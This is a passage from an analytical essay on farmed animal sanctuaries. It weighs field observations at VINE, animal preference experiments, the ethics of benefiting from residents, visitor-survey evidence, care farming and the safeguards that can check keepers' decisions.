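The most detailed study of what residents do with their choices is by Blattner and colleagues. In late April 2018, eight researchers from philosophy, law, politics and geography spent four days at VINE, which then had over 600 animals of about 18 species. They used multispecies ethnography, which adapts the anthropologist's practice of living alongside people to communities that include animals. The researchers fed residents, helped build fences and welcomed new arrivals while they watched, and talked with four of the people who live or work there.

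Before the visit, two of the researchers wrote an ethics protocol based on the rules for research with vulnerable people. It covered how to tell whether an animal was taking part willingly and how far to trust stories from keepers. Afterwards the researchers pooled their field notes and drew four themes from them: space, routine, social roles and social norms. They refined the definitions as they sorted the notes, and also went back through their photographs and videos.

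Under the theme of space, Blattner and colleagues found residents using parts of the sanctuary in ways nobody had planned. The two chickens who refused to leave the infirmary were one example. Ducks had occupied a coop meant for roosters, geese who disliked the big pond bathed in a water trough, and other birds used the cab of an abandoned truck as a sunroom on a cool day. A small goat called Mirena had got into the middle of the bale feeder, where she could reach the good hay. The researchers acknowledge that one animal's choice of place can shut others out, as the ducks' choice of coop presumably did.

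Routine can support agency even when people set the feeding times and health checks, because residents who know what will happen next can plan around it, as Autumn does at breakfast. Residents also make their own routines. The sheep usually grazed in the lower pasture twice a day and rested near the aviary. When VINE handed out unsold groceries, the alpacas stood in the middle of the crowd even though they did not much like the food. Blattner and colleagues care most about whether a resident can get a routine changed, as the birds did with their health checks, and they put castration at the other extreme.

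A social role is a pattern of behaviour that others recognise and expect of someone. Blattner and colleagues describe four at VINE: guardian, teacher, friend and parent. When the researchers approached the hill herd, a horned cow called Equinox kept leaving his hay to check on them while the others ate, and he did the same the next day. In the yard, a goose got up to intercept a chicken who was chasing another and honked at her. The clearest case of teaching involved hens who arrived during the visit after spending their whole lives in a laboratory, drinking from sipper bottles. They did not know how to drink from a basin or forage, and the researchers watched them learn both from the residents. People also teach. Kevin Cudabac lifts small chickens onto high places, out of reach of larger chickens, until they go up by themselves.

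Blattner and colleagues sometimes stretch the idea of a role too far. They count cats as guardians because having cats around discourages rats, even when a cat doesn't intend to do so. By their own definition, a cat who lies in the barn because she likes it there is exercising agency. But the absence of rats is only an effect of her being there, and they exclude mere effects, such as those of a tornado, from agency. They admit that calling an act guarding instead of caring or teaching is somewhat arbitrary.

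Blattner and colleagues describe three social norms, or customary rules, among the residents. Residents tolerate one another, including newcomers of other species, though the chickens will tear apart a frog who strays into their space. They are also careful around one another. Cows stepped over the birds under their feet, and those with horns did not use them to drive others from food. Finally, residents touch one another freely. The researchers had resolved never to touch a resident first, but they relaxed the rule after four days of licks, nudges and pecks. People enforce some of the norms too, usually by calling out "no running!" in the barn.

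The boldest claim about norms concerns the former fighting roosters, whose bullying made VINE feel "like a prison yard" to jones until the 90 hens arrived. Blattner and colleagues give much of the credit for the change to the hens' preference for gentler roosters. That preference may have helped, but the roosters would have needed time to learn that bullying no longer benefited them. The hens would have distracted them at once, which better fits an overnight change.

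### How far to trust the findings

Even if all eight researchers had watched for ten hours on each of the four days, and no two had watched the same animal at once, each of 600 residents would have had only about half an hour of attention. In practice the bold ones got far more. Blattner and colleagues name 13 cows, sheep, turkeys and an alpaca who greeted them enthusiastically, while Valkyrie the pig ignored them or hid. A visit in April also can't show how residents share a barn in January.

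The observers wanted VINE to succeed. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had given it modest donations, and Donaldson had already argued for sanctuaries of this kind in her work with Kymlicka. The group says it had no hypotheses to test, but also that it expected to find social norms. Sympathy probably helped the researchers notice things that a less interested visitor would miss. It could also have led them to see a norm of carefulness where a sceptic would see cows watching where they step. The study does not include counts of near misses and tramplings made by someone who did not know what the group hoped to find. Such counts would help to settle this.

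Much of the best material comes from keepers, who know the residents far better than any visitor. According to Wylie and jones, for example, some roosters stay close to their rivals to keep an eye on them, and a newcomer could easily mistake these pairs for friends. But keepers are also describing the results of their own work. Drawing on six interviews and six days of observation connected with Danish sanctuaries, Leth found in *Centering Animals* that staff need to emphasise residents' potential to flourish to promote their cause, even when the prospects of recovery are more complicated. That is a reason to separate what the researchers saw at VINE from what they were told, and to consider other explanations.

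| Finding at VINE | Who saw it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two recovered chickens stayed in the infirmary | Keepers, before the visit | Fear of the yard |
| Laboratory hens learned to drink from a basin | The researchers | Thirst, and working it out for themselves |
| Equinox watched the visitors while his herd ate | The researchers, on two days | He is more nervous than the others |
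| Cows stepped over birds | The researchers | Cows may do this on any farm |
| Roosters grew calmer after 90 hens arrived | Keepers, before the visit | The hens distracted them |

Studying a comparison site would test several of these explanations. If cows on an ordinary mixed farm step over chickens just as carefully, the habit has little to do with VINE. Blattner and colleagues studied only one sanctuary, which they describe as an outlier for how much its species mix. Shen later studied the same place, adding detail but no comparison. Leth's Danish sanctuaries cannot serve as a comparison either, because she was mainly asking how to do such research. But she reports that rabbits there had turned part of a hen house into a nesting area, which shows that residents elsewhere also put buildings to their own use.

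Blattner and colleagues call their analysis "preliminary and somewhat speculative", and they do not claim that residents need people in order to have a community. Their evidence shows that some cows, sheep and hens will make friends across species, rearrange their surroundings and alter a routine when they have the chance. One clear case is enough to refute the view that these animals cannot do such things. But the evidence is much too limited to show how many residents do them, or whether VINE's methods are the cause.

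The study also examines whether farmed animals want to live with people at all, which is hard to tell when they are fenced in. A cow may stay inside an electric fence only because it stops her from leaving. If a duck flies out and comes back, that is some evidence that she wants to be there, although she may be returning for the food.

### Preferences learned in a cage

Even a correctly read choice may be a poor guide to what is good for a resident. Blattner and colleagues say we should assume that life on farms has given many of VINE's residents adaptive preferences, which form when someone adjusts to narrow options and stops wanting what she could never have. They apply this to two emus who wanted to live apart from the Commons, perhaps because of their earlier confinement, but they accept most other choices as showing what residents really want. Similarly, the chickens in the infirmary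 may like it there, or they may have learned to feel safe only in small, enclosed rooms.

Experiments show that past experience can shape an animal's choice. In a preference test, researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which one she picks most often or spends most time with. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, gave hens a choice between a battery cage and an outside run. The hens clearly preferred the run, but their past experience strongly influenced the choice. Hens from battery cages came to prefer the run only once it was familiar. *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*, a review, reports that cows spent from 8% to 72% of the available time on pasture, depending on the study, and that the cows who spent 8% had grown up indoors.

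Other preferences seem to depend less on the past. In Dawkins (1978), *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, hens chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor. Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, and reports no significant difference between hens from battery cages and hens who had lived outdoors. But with only 16 birds, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Three of the 16 preferred wire to grass, so even a strong general preference doesn't reliably predict what a particular hen will prefer.

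Keepers can easily misuse the idea of adaptive preferences. They can blame a resident's past for a choice they dislike, or accept a timid choice as her settled wish because it suits them. It is fairer to give the resident more experience of the alternative and see what she chooses. VINE's keepers could leave the infirmary door open for some weeks, with food and familiar companions just outside. If the chickens explored the yard and still returned to the infirmary, their choice would deserve much more weight than it did on the day they recovered.

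However, no amount of experience will show what a broiler would want if breeders had not given her such a strong appetite.

### Cows at a weighted gate

A preference test shows which option an animal likes better. To measure how much she wants it, researchers use a motivation test, in which she has to work to reach it. In *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017) had cows push a weighted gate. The more weight a cow will push to reach something, the more she presumably wants it. Because some cows are stronger than others, the researchers compared how hard they pushed for pasture with how hard they pushed for fresh feed, which cows certainly want. The cows pushed at least as hard for pasture as for feed, and hardest in the evening. Fewer than 5% of the ten million dairy cows giving milk in the United States can go out to pasture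 in the grazing season.

Cattle might also enjoy pushing a gate for its own sake. *A Case for Eustress in Grazing Animals* describes penned cattle who pushed one to get forage although plenty of the same forage lay in an open feeder. In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, ten cows pushed about as hard for a mechanical brush as for fresh feed, but less hard for an empty space, which served as a control. Because they had to push the gate each time, the extra effort must have been for the brush or the feed. The comparison with feed still depends on hunger, since a cow who has just eaten will push less for a meal and make the brush look more valuable.

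Unlike the VINE study, these experiments don't require anyone to interpret a cow's expression, and researchers, including sceptics, can repeat them. They are probably the best evidence available to a sanctuary deciding between a brush and a new gate to the pasture.

A preference test can rank only the options on offer. When Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and a large indoor pen, they showed no preference, possibly because two bare indoor spaces seemed much the same to them. Had Dawkins not also offered an outside run, a farmer could have concluded that hens do not mind cages. In Dawkins (1981), *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, hens entered cages with litter on the floor even though they could hardly turn round inside. They did so because they badly wanted the litter, which does not mean that they wanted to live in a tiny cage.

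Blattner and colleagues argue more broadly that welfare scientists let farmed animals choose their bedding or food but treat their lives as farmed animals as fixed, and never ask whether they want to live with people or on what terms. This fits the test with grass and wire, from which Dawkins concluded that farms could improve cages even where they could not make them much bigger. It fits the test with pasture less well, since moving outdoors changes what a cow eats, where she lies and how much she can walk. Researchers could use the same method to offer larger choices, but they usually offer small ones because farms pay for the research or have to put the results into practice.

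A sanctuary could offer larger choices. Suppose VINE wanted to know whether a cow would rather live with the hill herd or in the Commons. Keepers could give her several weeks in each, so that both were familiar, then let her move freely between them for a year while they recorded where she was. They would need to provide the same hay in both places, since a difference in hay might affect her choice. The trial would also need to include a winter, because a cow who prefers the hill in summer may prefer the barn when it's cold.

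Such a trial would compare two ways of life as the cow experiences them, which is close to macro-agency. It would not show whether a cow who chose the hill preferred the place or the friends she has there, and it could not make her aware of dangers she has never met, such as a fall on a remote slope. It also could not include life without keepers, because a cow who spent her trial weeks beyond VINE's land might be impounded or shot before she could choose.

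## When keeping an animal becomes using it

Residents who can choose how to spend the day sometimes do things that are useful to people. A pig may dig up ground that a keeper wants to plant, and a sheep who pushes her head into a visitor's hand may lead the visitor to donate. Sanctuaries commonly promise not to exploit their residents, but keepers disagree about whether benefiting in these ways breaks that promise.

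### Four conditions and a stricter rule

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that people can benefit from an animal without exploiting her. In their view, it becomes exploitation if any of the following is true:

1. People coerce or manipulate her into doing something she does not want to do.
2. The activity is dangerous or otherwise unsuitable for her.
3. It is out of balance with the rest of her life.
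4. People ignore or belittle what she contributes.

They add that preventing an animal from contributing can harm it. Animals often enjoy using a skill or working with someone else, and some prefer working for food to getting it free.

Many keepers follow a stricter rule of treating any human benefit from a resident as suspect. Donaldson and Kymlicka report that most sanctuaries are wary of anything that looks like work. Some ban every kind of "contribution", while others sell wool or manure or run therapy programmes. The rule fits the aim of veganism, which the Open Sanctuary Project defines as eliminating the exploitation of animals as far as possible. The rule goes too far if taken literally, because a keeper who enjoys a cow's company benefits from her. It makes more sense as a precaution. If a sanctuary earns money from its sheep, its keepers have a reason to manage them for money, and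 people are bad at noticing when such a reason has influenced them.

The four conditions are about what an animal does, so they miss some of this danger. A hen who lays an egg isn't working for anyone, and a cow being photographed is just standing there. In such cases, it helps to ask whether keepers would treat the animal the same way if her eggs or picture were worth nothing to them.

### Eggs, wool, guarding and rooting

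The two approaches often lead to different verdicts:

| Case | Under the four conditions | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs fed back to the hens | Acceptable | Acceptable, since the hens benefit |
| Spare eggs fed to cats, pigs or foxes | Acceptable | Doubtful if it saves the sanctuary money |
| Wool sold after necessary shearing | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Dogs who guard other residents | Acceptable unless dangerous or constant | Doubtful, since it saves keepers work |
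| Pigs whose rooting prepares a garden | Acceptable if they can stop | Doubtful, and wrong if people eat the crop |
| A resident's picture in an appeal for money | Acceptable | Suspect, though sanctuaries do it routinely |

Many sanctuaries feed eggs back to the hens to restore their calcium. Keepers at Farm Sanctuary also put eggs out for foxes. A hen who has walked away from an egg loses nothing when a fox eats it, but she may be worse off if her keepers come to rely on her eggs. A keeper who feeds a hen's eggs to the cats has a small reason not to pay for a hormone implant that would stop her laying. Keepers can avoid this by deciding about the implant before they find a use for any eggs.

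Wool is a harder case because shearing involves force. Breeders have produced sheep whose fleece never stops growing, so without shearing they overheat and flies lay eggs in the dirty wool. Most sheep dislike being held for it. Read literally, the condition about coercion would make shearing exploitative even if the keeper threw the fleece away, which can't be right. The keeper restrains the sheep for the sheep's own good, and selling the wool adds nothing to what she goes through if the keeper would have shorn her at the same time and in the same way regardless. Raw fleece from ordinary breeds often sells for less than the shearing costs, so a sanctuary has little temptation to keep sheep for it, but yarn with the sheep's name on the label might earn much more. A sanctuary that depended on that income could start to prefer long-woolled sheep to breeds that shed, and its customers would learn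 that sheep are for wool. Using the fleece as bedding or compost avoids both problems and costs the sanctuary very little.

Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that some dogs like to guard. VINE has two dogs who watch over its birds. Barking at a fox suits such a dog, but a sanctuary shouldn't expect him to fight a bear, even if he is willing, because breeders selected guardian dogs for that willingness. He also needs time off and companions besides the chickens.

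Rooting is easier to defend because pigs do it for pleasure wherever the ground is soft. A keeper who lets them into next year's vegetable bed gets the digging as a by-product. This would become exploitation if she shut them in after they had lost interest, or cut their food to make them dig harder. Donaldson and Kymlicka also mention an ox who carries hay to feeding stations. Unlike the pigs, he would never do this on his own, so someone has to train and load him. His keepers would need better evidence that he likes the work, for example that he walks up when they bring out the harness, and they would have to unload him when he tried to leave.

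A picture of a resident may be worth more to a sanctuary than all its wool and manure. Faunalytics' *Research Round-Up* describes a study in which omnivores were more likely to donate to a sanctuary, and to sign a petition, after seeing farmed animals with a name and a face than after seeing a group. Only 8% of people who give to farmed animal causes are vegan or vegetarian, so sanctuaries need omnivores' money. A photograph takes a few seconds and the animal is unaware of it, so it is hard to object on her behalf unless the keeper wakes a cow for the camera or holds up a frightened hen. But a sanctuary that refuses to sell wool because residents must not earn their keep breaks its own rule when it prints a named cow's picture on its appeal letter.

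### The ambassador and the red barn

Sanctuaries that follow the refuge and advocacy model also show residents to visitors in person, as "ambassadors" for animals still on farms. A guide tells visitors where a pig came from, perhaps beside a gestation crate like the one she lived in, before they meet her. Unlike a human ambassador, the pig hasn't accepted the role and doesn't know she has it.

Donaldson and Kymlicka say such a visit can closely resemble a day at the zoo. Some sanctuaries choose sites near large cities to attract day trippers, who stay in the visitors' areas and look at animals in theirs. Like sanctuaries, zoos call their animals ambassadors, though for wild relatives, and invite the public to "adopt" one and follow it online. Sanctuaries can reply that they do not capture wild animals, split up families for breeding or kill surplus young, and that most let visitors touch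 only residents who seek contact. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that casual visitors, especially small children, may not notice these differences. They also cite research suggesting that zoos teach visitors very little and serve mainly as entertainment.

Some evidence suggests that sanctuary visitors look at animals differently. *The ‘Sanctuary Gap’*, a review of research on wildlife sanctuary tourism, describes a comparison of photographs that tourists posted online. Sanctuary visitors mostly posted pictures of the animals alone, while visitors to other non-zoo attractions with captive animals often posted selfies with them. This may show more respect, or it may only show that wildlife sanctuaries keep people too far away for a selfie, unlike Farm Sanctuary, where visitors stroke the cows.

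How residents experience visitors is less clear. One woman told Faunalytics that sheep had "engulfed" her at Farm Sanctuary, and sheep who crowd round a stranger presumably want to. Chickens may see strange people as a threat, and the Open Sanctuary Project reports that they seem more comfortable with trees and shrubs to hide under. *Looking for Visitor's Effect in Sanctuaries*, a study of chimpanzees, notes that researchers have studied visitors' effects on animals a lot in zoos but very little in sanctuaries. It suggests that these effects depend largely on whether the animals can retreat out of sight and whether visitors come with a guide. A hen can choose whether to join a tour only if she can leave, so keepers who give her nowhere to hide are coercing her into appearing.

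Donaldson and Kymlicka also worry that the farm setting may mislead visitors. Few of them have seen inside a factory farm, so they can't clearly picture how a sanctuary differs from one. The sanctuary looks like the farms they know from children's books, and they may go home believing that cows belong on farms and only need nicer farmers. For this reason, one activist Donaldson and Kymlicka quote co-founded a "micro-sanctuary" that brings formerly farmed animals into suburban life.

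### What visitors do afterwards

In 2015 Donaldson and Kymlicka wrote that nobody had systematically studied whether visiting a sanctuary changes what people eat. Sanctuaries had plenty of moving anecdotes, but the belief that tours worked was perhaps "more an article of faith than a well-established fact". They also doubted that any change would last, because a recent American poll had found that only one in five people who became vegetarian or vegan stuck to it.

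The main study since then is one that Farm Sanctuary commissioned from Faunalytics. Between July and September 2019, 1,230 visitors to Farm Sanctuary's two sites filled in a paper survey, about 220 before the tour and 1,010 after it. The researchers assigned the timing at random. Among those who were not already vegan, 53% of those surveyed before the tour planned to change their diet, compared with 70% of those surveyed after it. Because the timing was random, the tour very probably caused most of this difference. The share who intended to go vegan was 9% before and 15% after, but that difference was not statistically significant.

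In the survey, visitors' average score for connecting their diet with animal suffering rose from 3.33 to 3.60 out of 4. The two groups did not differ on whether farmed animals have unique personalities, or on whether they feel pain and pleasure as dogs and cats do. Most visitors already agreed strongly with both statements when they arrived, so the ambassadors had little left to teach them on these points. Sentient Media nevertheless reported "major changes in visitors' thoughts and feelings about farmed animals".

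When Faunalytics asked non-vegetarians which part of the tour had most interested them in changing their diet, 53% chose learning about cruelty and 23% chose observing and learning about the animals. This weakens the case for putting animals on display, since a sanctuary can show a film about cruelty without them. But the 22 visitors Faunalytics interviewed remembered meeting the animals best, and a film may be more persuasive when someone has just met a turkey. A sanctuary could test how much the animals add by giving some visitors the film and the talk without meeting them.

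The evidence on what people later ate is much weaker than the evidence on what they intended to eat. Faunalytics emailed the 559 people who had given a valid address and received 215 usable replies two to three months after the visits. Those who replied said they were eating less of every type of animal product, and a third of the omnivores had moved towards veganism. But compared with those who did not reply, they had eaten fewer animal products to begin with, wanted more strongly to cut down, and had enjoyed the tour more. The follow-up also had no comparison group. Nearly half claimed to have visited Farm Sanctuary in the past two months, which the researchers attributed mostly to faulty memory, so their recollections of what they had eaten may also be unreliable.

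If the third of responding omnivores who reported changing their diet really did, and nobody who ignored the email did, then about 6% of all the omnivores surveyed changed their diet. The true figure could be lower if some people exaggerated, or much higher if many who ignored the email also changed.

Other evidence from sanctuaries adds little. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Follow-Up Questions for Faunalytics (2017)*, Faunalytics mentions a sanctuary that compared three of its programmes, found that tours were the most effective and moved resources to them, but gives no figures. The Open Sanctuary Project advises sanctuaries to hand out surveys on the spot because few people complete them by email. This should get more replies, but the answers mostly show what people intend to do.

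Research on other kinds of advocacy gives reason for caution about how much sanctuary visits change what people eat. In Faunalytics' *Planting Seeds*, 41% of people who had come across animal advocacy said it had led them to eat fewer animal products. Faunalytics thinks its percentages are probably much too high, partly because they rely on memory, and especially for advocacy that people choose for themselves, such as books. People also choose to visit sanctuaries, so surveys of visitors could overstate the effect in the same way. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem with a randomised trial of pamphlets at a college, tracking about 200,000 meals. It found small reductions in the first semester, such as 1.6 percentage points less beef among women, and no significant overall effect in the long term. A sanctuary visit could well do more than a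 pamphlet. A sanctuary near a college could test this by offering free visits to randomly chosen students and comparing their later meals with other students'.

The worry about the red barn is harder to assess, since Faunalytics reports no question about whether animals belong on farms. The nearest evidence comes from a working dairy with 500 cattle, where Ventura, von Keyserlingk and colleagues surveyed 50 people before and after a tour (*What Difference Does a Visit Make?*, 2016). According to the UBC Animal Welfare Program, a quarter of them came away with a better opinion of the cows' lives and a third with a worse one. They were reassured about food and gentle handling, but troubled by the lack of pasture and the early removal of calves. Sanctuary visitors see the gentle handling without those drawbacks, so a sanctuary that offers only cuddles and a picnic area might make farming look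 better than a real farm does. Farm Sanctuary's tour seems to prevent this by starting with footage of abuse, since visitors left more convinced that their diet causes suffering.

### VINE without tours

VINE had no public visitor programme when Blattner and colleagues studied it in 2018. *Listen to Us* (Thomsen, Borrie and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with sanctuaries that promote veganism, and describes it as working with other social justice movements for political and economic change. This overstates the difference, since the "V" in VINE stands for veganism. But according to Donaldson and Kymlicka, VINE takes in dairy cows as part of a campaign to move Vermont to a plant-based economy, which depends less on persuading individual visitors to change what they eat.

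A sanctuary without tours gives up ticket sales, gift shop sales and the chance to recruit donors in person. The lost sales may be modest. When Faunalytics did its study, Farm Sanctuary had about 10,000 visitors a year and over 900 residents, or roughly 11 visitors per resident. If each visitor spent an assumed $20, that would bring in about $220 per resident, which would not pay for a year of implants for one hen. Losing future donors probably matters more. A sanctuary like VINE has to find donors through its website, social media, talks and personal contacts, and then depends on their donations. Its residents' names and stories still help to raise money, but sharing them online doesn't require strangers to enter the animals' yards.

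Donaldson and Kymlicka want sanctuaries to stay open to people, but would replace many of the day visitors with artists, farmers, teachers, researchers and others who stay for weeks or years. They would also build ties with local schools and homes for the elderly. The animals would then meet people who are neither their keepers nor their audience, and would be "pioneers of a just future" instead of "ambassadors of an unjust present".

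### Care farming

Care farming, which uses farm work as a form of health care, could turn that idea into regular shared work. *City of sanctuary* (Steelman, 2025) argues that care farming and animal rights can solve practical problems for each other. Care farms tend to put people's needs first, and recognising the animals in law and custom as members of society would help to correct this. Animals recognised in this way would still need places in public life, which a large network of care farms could provide.

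Steelman makes the case through three fictional scenes, so the proposal is untested. It is still the strongest argument for shared work at sanctuaries, because animals and people could both gain something that display does not offer. Donaldson and Kymlicka count meaningful work among the main reasons people with intellectual disabilities live well at Botton Village, where the jobs include farming. A patient who grooms the same donkey every week gets to know him in a way that a day visitor cannot. Health services might also pay for the work, which would make a sanctuary less dependent on appeals. *Duties to Socialise with Domesticated Animals* goes further, arguing that people have a duty to keep domesticated animals company, which they can fulfil by taking part in sanctuaries. That duty would need an exception for residents who avoid people, such as Valkyrie, a pig at VINE.

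The payment also creates the main risk. If a clinic pays by the session, the sanctuary loses money whenever a donkey walks away, so his keepers have a reason to tie him up. Some patients will be rough or unpredictable, and an animal who tolerates them may have to work every day because the others refuse. A care farm could reduce these risks by limiting each animal's hours, leaving the gate open during sessions and guaranteeing care for animals who stop taking part. The clinic would also have to pay a fixed annual amount, so that the sanctuary doesn't lose money when a donkey leaves after ten minutes.

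## Who decides for residents, and who can overrule the keepers

A care farm can limit a donkey's hours and leave his gate open, but the keeper who makes those rules can also drop them. The same is true of nearly every protection a resident has. Keepers decide whom to admit, where to put fences, which animals to have castrated and when one should die. Most keepers mean well, but they can still be wrong, and a resident then needs someone else who can step in.

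### Goffman's total institution

In 1961 the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "total institution" for a place where many people in the same situation live together, cut off from society for a long time, under a routine that others run. Asylums, prisons and orphanages are the classic examples. Later researchers applied the idea to places people enter by choice, such as homeless shelters, women's refuges and retirement homes. Donaldson and Kymlicka report that these researchers found such places can meet basic needs fairly well but control almost everything else. Staff design the routines partly for their own convenience and legal protection, and residents have few ways to object.

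Donaldson and Kymlicka see the same structure in sanctuaries, where people make the decisions and animals live under them. They worry that caring for animals makes this control harder to notice. A keeper who spends her days treating wounds rightly thinks of herself as a carer, but may not see that she also stops a goat from doing what he wants. Donaldson and Kymlicka list the excuses that follow, such as "That's too risky", "You should see what we rescued them from" and "He's a 'problem' pig". Any of these may be true on a given day, but almost any restriction looks mild compared with a farm, so keepers have little reason to reconsider it.

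Most of the mission statements Donaldson and Kymlicka read did not mention residents' rights or any procedure for representing residents in decisions. VINE was an exception. They accept that keepers may respect residents' interests informally, but that respect can end when a keeper leaves or gets tired.

The comparison with asylums is partly unfair to sanctuaries. Goffman described institutions that took away a new patient's clothes, belongings and place in the outside world, whereas a hen from a battery cage had none of these to lose and gains a perch and a name. But the comparison also understates how much she depends on her keepers' judgement, because, unlike a patient, she can't complain to a visitor or describe the place after leaving it.

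### Three Ps and a village in Yorkshire

How much control is acceptable depends partly on how long it lasts. The residents of a women's refuge can expect to leave and live without its rules, but a cow may stay at a sanctuary for 15 years while interns come and go within months. She has no other life to return to, so she will never have whatever the rules deny her. This is why Donaldson and Kymlicka reject temporary refuges as a model for sanctuaries.

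They look instead to the disability movement, which has spent some forty years replacing asylums with other ways of living. Its advocates speak of three Ps: protection from harm, provision of food, shelter and treatment, and participation in decisions that affect one's own life. Supporters of asylums defended them as a good way to secure the first two. Campaigners added participation because a person can be safe and well fed and still have no control over where she lives or with whom. In Donaldson and Kymlicka's terms, residents who have only protection and provision are wards, and participation would make them citizens.

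A cow can't vote, so she can participate only in decisions about her everyday life: her companions, the ground she walks on, her routine and any work she does. The frail cow who kept asking to join VINE's hill herd participated in this way, because her keepers changed their plan for her. Donaldson and Kymlicka admit that one sanctuary can't give animals everything they would have as citizens, since that would also require changes to property law, zoning and public health insurance.

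The intentional community model, in which residents help shape the place, applies these ideas to sanctuaries. An intentional community is a group of people who choose to live together to pursue a shared way of life. At Botton Village, Donaldson and Kymlicka's human example, people without disabilities are the neighbours, workmates and host families of those with intellectual disabilities, not their paid carers. The village pools its labour and resources, and villagers with disabilities help make decisions and have clear ways to bring their concerns into village policies. Randell and Cumella found that these villagers were very satisfied with their lives, partly because staff did not openly dominate them.

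Critics say such villages segregate people with disabilities again, or let members retreat from the struggle to reform the rest of society. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that a village must be separate enough to try out a new way of life and connected enough to influence the rest of society. They think Botton manages both, because it trades with the surrounding region and belongs to the wider Camphill movement. This answers the charge of retreat better than the charge of segregation, because someone who would rather live in a town gains little from the village's influence on it.

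Botton also relies on protections that a sanctuary lacks. A villager can say that a rule doesn't suit him, a relative can complain for him, and he may be able to move away. A sanctuary could copy the village's friendlier arrangements without these protections, and its keepers might believe they had abolished the hierarchy while they still controlled access to medicine.

Some defenders of sanctuaries think this reorganisation matters less. Weisberg argues in *Sanctuaries as Refusal* that every vegan sanctuary that respects animals' rights is already a political act, because it refuses to treat animals as things to use. That may well be true of what a sanctuary means to outsiders, but it doesn't help a resident whose keeper has misjudged him. Weisberg also exaggerates in saying that sanctuaries like VINE reject paternalism outright, since VINE shuts Baldy the rooster in his coop every night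 against his will. Keepers who believe they have given up paternalism may be slower to notice when they practise it.

### Four checks on a keeper who is wrong

VINE's founders like to make important decisions in the barn, among the residents. According to jones, this keeps people from treating the animals as abstractions. It probably prevents some mistakes, because it must be harder to approve cramped housing while a cow is trying to squeeze past. But Donaldson and Kymlicka go too far when they describe the animals' presence as a check on the discussion. A sheep doesn't know that the people beside her are deciding whether to castrate her companion, and she can't object when they do. A keeper who wrongly believes she is content will still believe it after looking at her. Meeting in the barn also favours the animals who happen to be there over the hill cows, the shy pigs and every animal still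 waiting for a place.

An appointed advocate could also speak for those who are absent. Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest giving someone the job of asking hard questions whenever keepers justify a restriction by safety, practicality, urgency or efficiency. At VINE, the advocate might have asked why staff coaxed Faith the cow back from the ferns outside the fence but let Gaia the hen roam the forest. Her influence would depend on her powers, which Donaldson and Kymlicka do not specify, because a founder who appoints, pays and can dismiss her is free to ignore her.

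To be of much use, an advocate would need access to medical records, a right to speak to the board, and the power to delay a decision until someone else reviews it. Delaying a healthy ram's castration or an old cow's adoption does little harm, but delaying treatment could kill a cow with pneumonia, so emergencies would have to be exempt. The advocate may also misread an animal, which makes a power to delay safer than a power to decide. A small sanctuary where one couple does all the work may have nobody to appoint, but two neighbouring sanctuaries could each supply an advocate for the other.

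Outside experts are better at catching errors of fact. Donaldson and Kymlicka want sanctuaries to involve vets, specialists in animal behaviour, and animal advocates from elsewhere. A vet can tell a keeper that a lame hen has a sprain rather than a fatal virus. She can also refuse to castrate or kill an animal, which stops the keeper at least until he finds another vet. But she usually comes only when the keeper calls, and she cannot make him pay for treatment.

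Experts also bring habits from their other work. Eccles and Chang point out in *The Inescapable Harms of Animal Agriculture* that vets who serve sanctuaries spend most of their time on industrial farms. A vet who visits twice a year may know more than the keeper about pigs in general but much less about a particular pig. Expertise also can't settle whether giving that pig more freedom is worth a higher risk of injury.

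The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries, which keepers do not control, can compare a sanctuary with detailed written standards and refuse to accredit it, which might cost the sanctuary donations. This puts some pressure on a large organisation such as Farm Sanctuary. But a keeper who expects to fail need not apply. And because many small sanctuaries cannot afford to meet the standards, accreditation tends to leave out the sanctuaries where one person is most likely to decide everything alone.

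An inspector will also notice a dirty barn more easily than a cow living with the wrong herd. Sometimes the standards may even support the keeper's mistake. Because the standards rule out breeding, a sanctuary is unlikely to lose accreditation for castrating a ram who could have had a vasectomy.

A charity's board can overrule a keeper because it can change the rules or dismiss a manager. It is a weak safeguard if the founder chose its members or if they hear only the founder's side. It would be much stronger if an advocate from another sanctuary could delay irreversible decisions and bring them to the board. How well the board decided would still depend on how closely anyone had watched the animal.

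### Who gets a place, and who pays for it

Even a sanctuary with perfect safeguards would have to turn animals away. A sanctuary that follows what Donaldson and Kymlicka call the "Noah's Ark model" takes a sample of species for visitors to meet. It must also choose between the animals whom breeding has damaged most, who best illustrate the industry, and hardier heritage breeds, who will probably have better lives.

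Donaldson and Kymlicka would begin with the animals rather than the lesson, asking who would thrive on this land and in this climate, and whether a newcomer would crowd the residents or threaten their friendships. This would protect residents from a founder who can't bear to turn animals away. But it favors current residents over animals who need a place, and the sickest of those animals will often do worst. A lame broiler chicken may be judged unlikely to thrive, though a few months of care might matter more to her than a better hillside would to a healthy goat.

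A care home can reasonably put its residents first because other institutions have duties to the people on its waiting list, but usually nobody has such a duty to a broiler chicken waiting for a sanctuary place. It seems fairer for a sanctuary to base the number of places on its residents' needs, and then give each free place to the animal who would gain most from it.

Keepers also have to divide money, space and time among the animals they have accepted. Suppose a sanctuary has $6,000 left. That would pay for an operation on one cow or, at the prices American keepers report, a year of implants for 10 to 20 hens. Keepers who simply count animals will always choose the hens, while a keeper who has known the cow for ten years and follows their feelings will probably save her and leave the hens with nothing. Keepers would do better to agree on a spending limit for each kind of case before any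 animal is ill. VINE's habit of making decisions in the animals' company could do harm here, because the animals standing nearest the keepers have an unfair advantage.

The anthropologist Elan Abrell, whose work Eccles and Chang draw on, spent 24 months studying how American rescue facilities handle such conflicts. The sites included a pet shelter in Texas, sanctuaries for exotic animals in Florida and Hawaii, and a farmed animal sanctuary in New York. Abrell found that residents become something like citizens, with limited rights to life, food and safety, but that keepers often sacrifice an individual's interests for the sake of the community. They sterilise animals to prevent overcrowding and isolate those they consider dangerous. Sometimes they feed some animals to others, or kill a resident because he is dangerous rather than euthanise him for his own sake.

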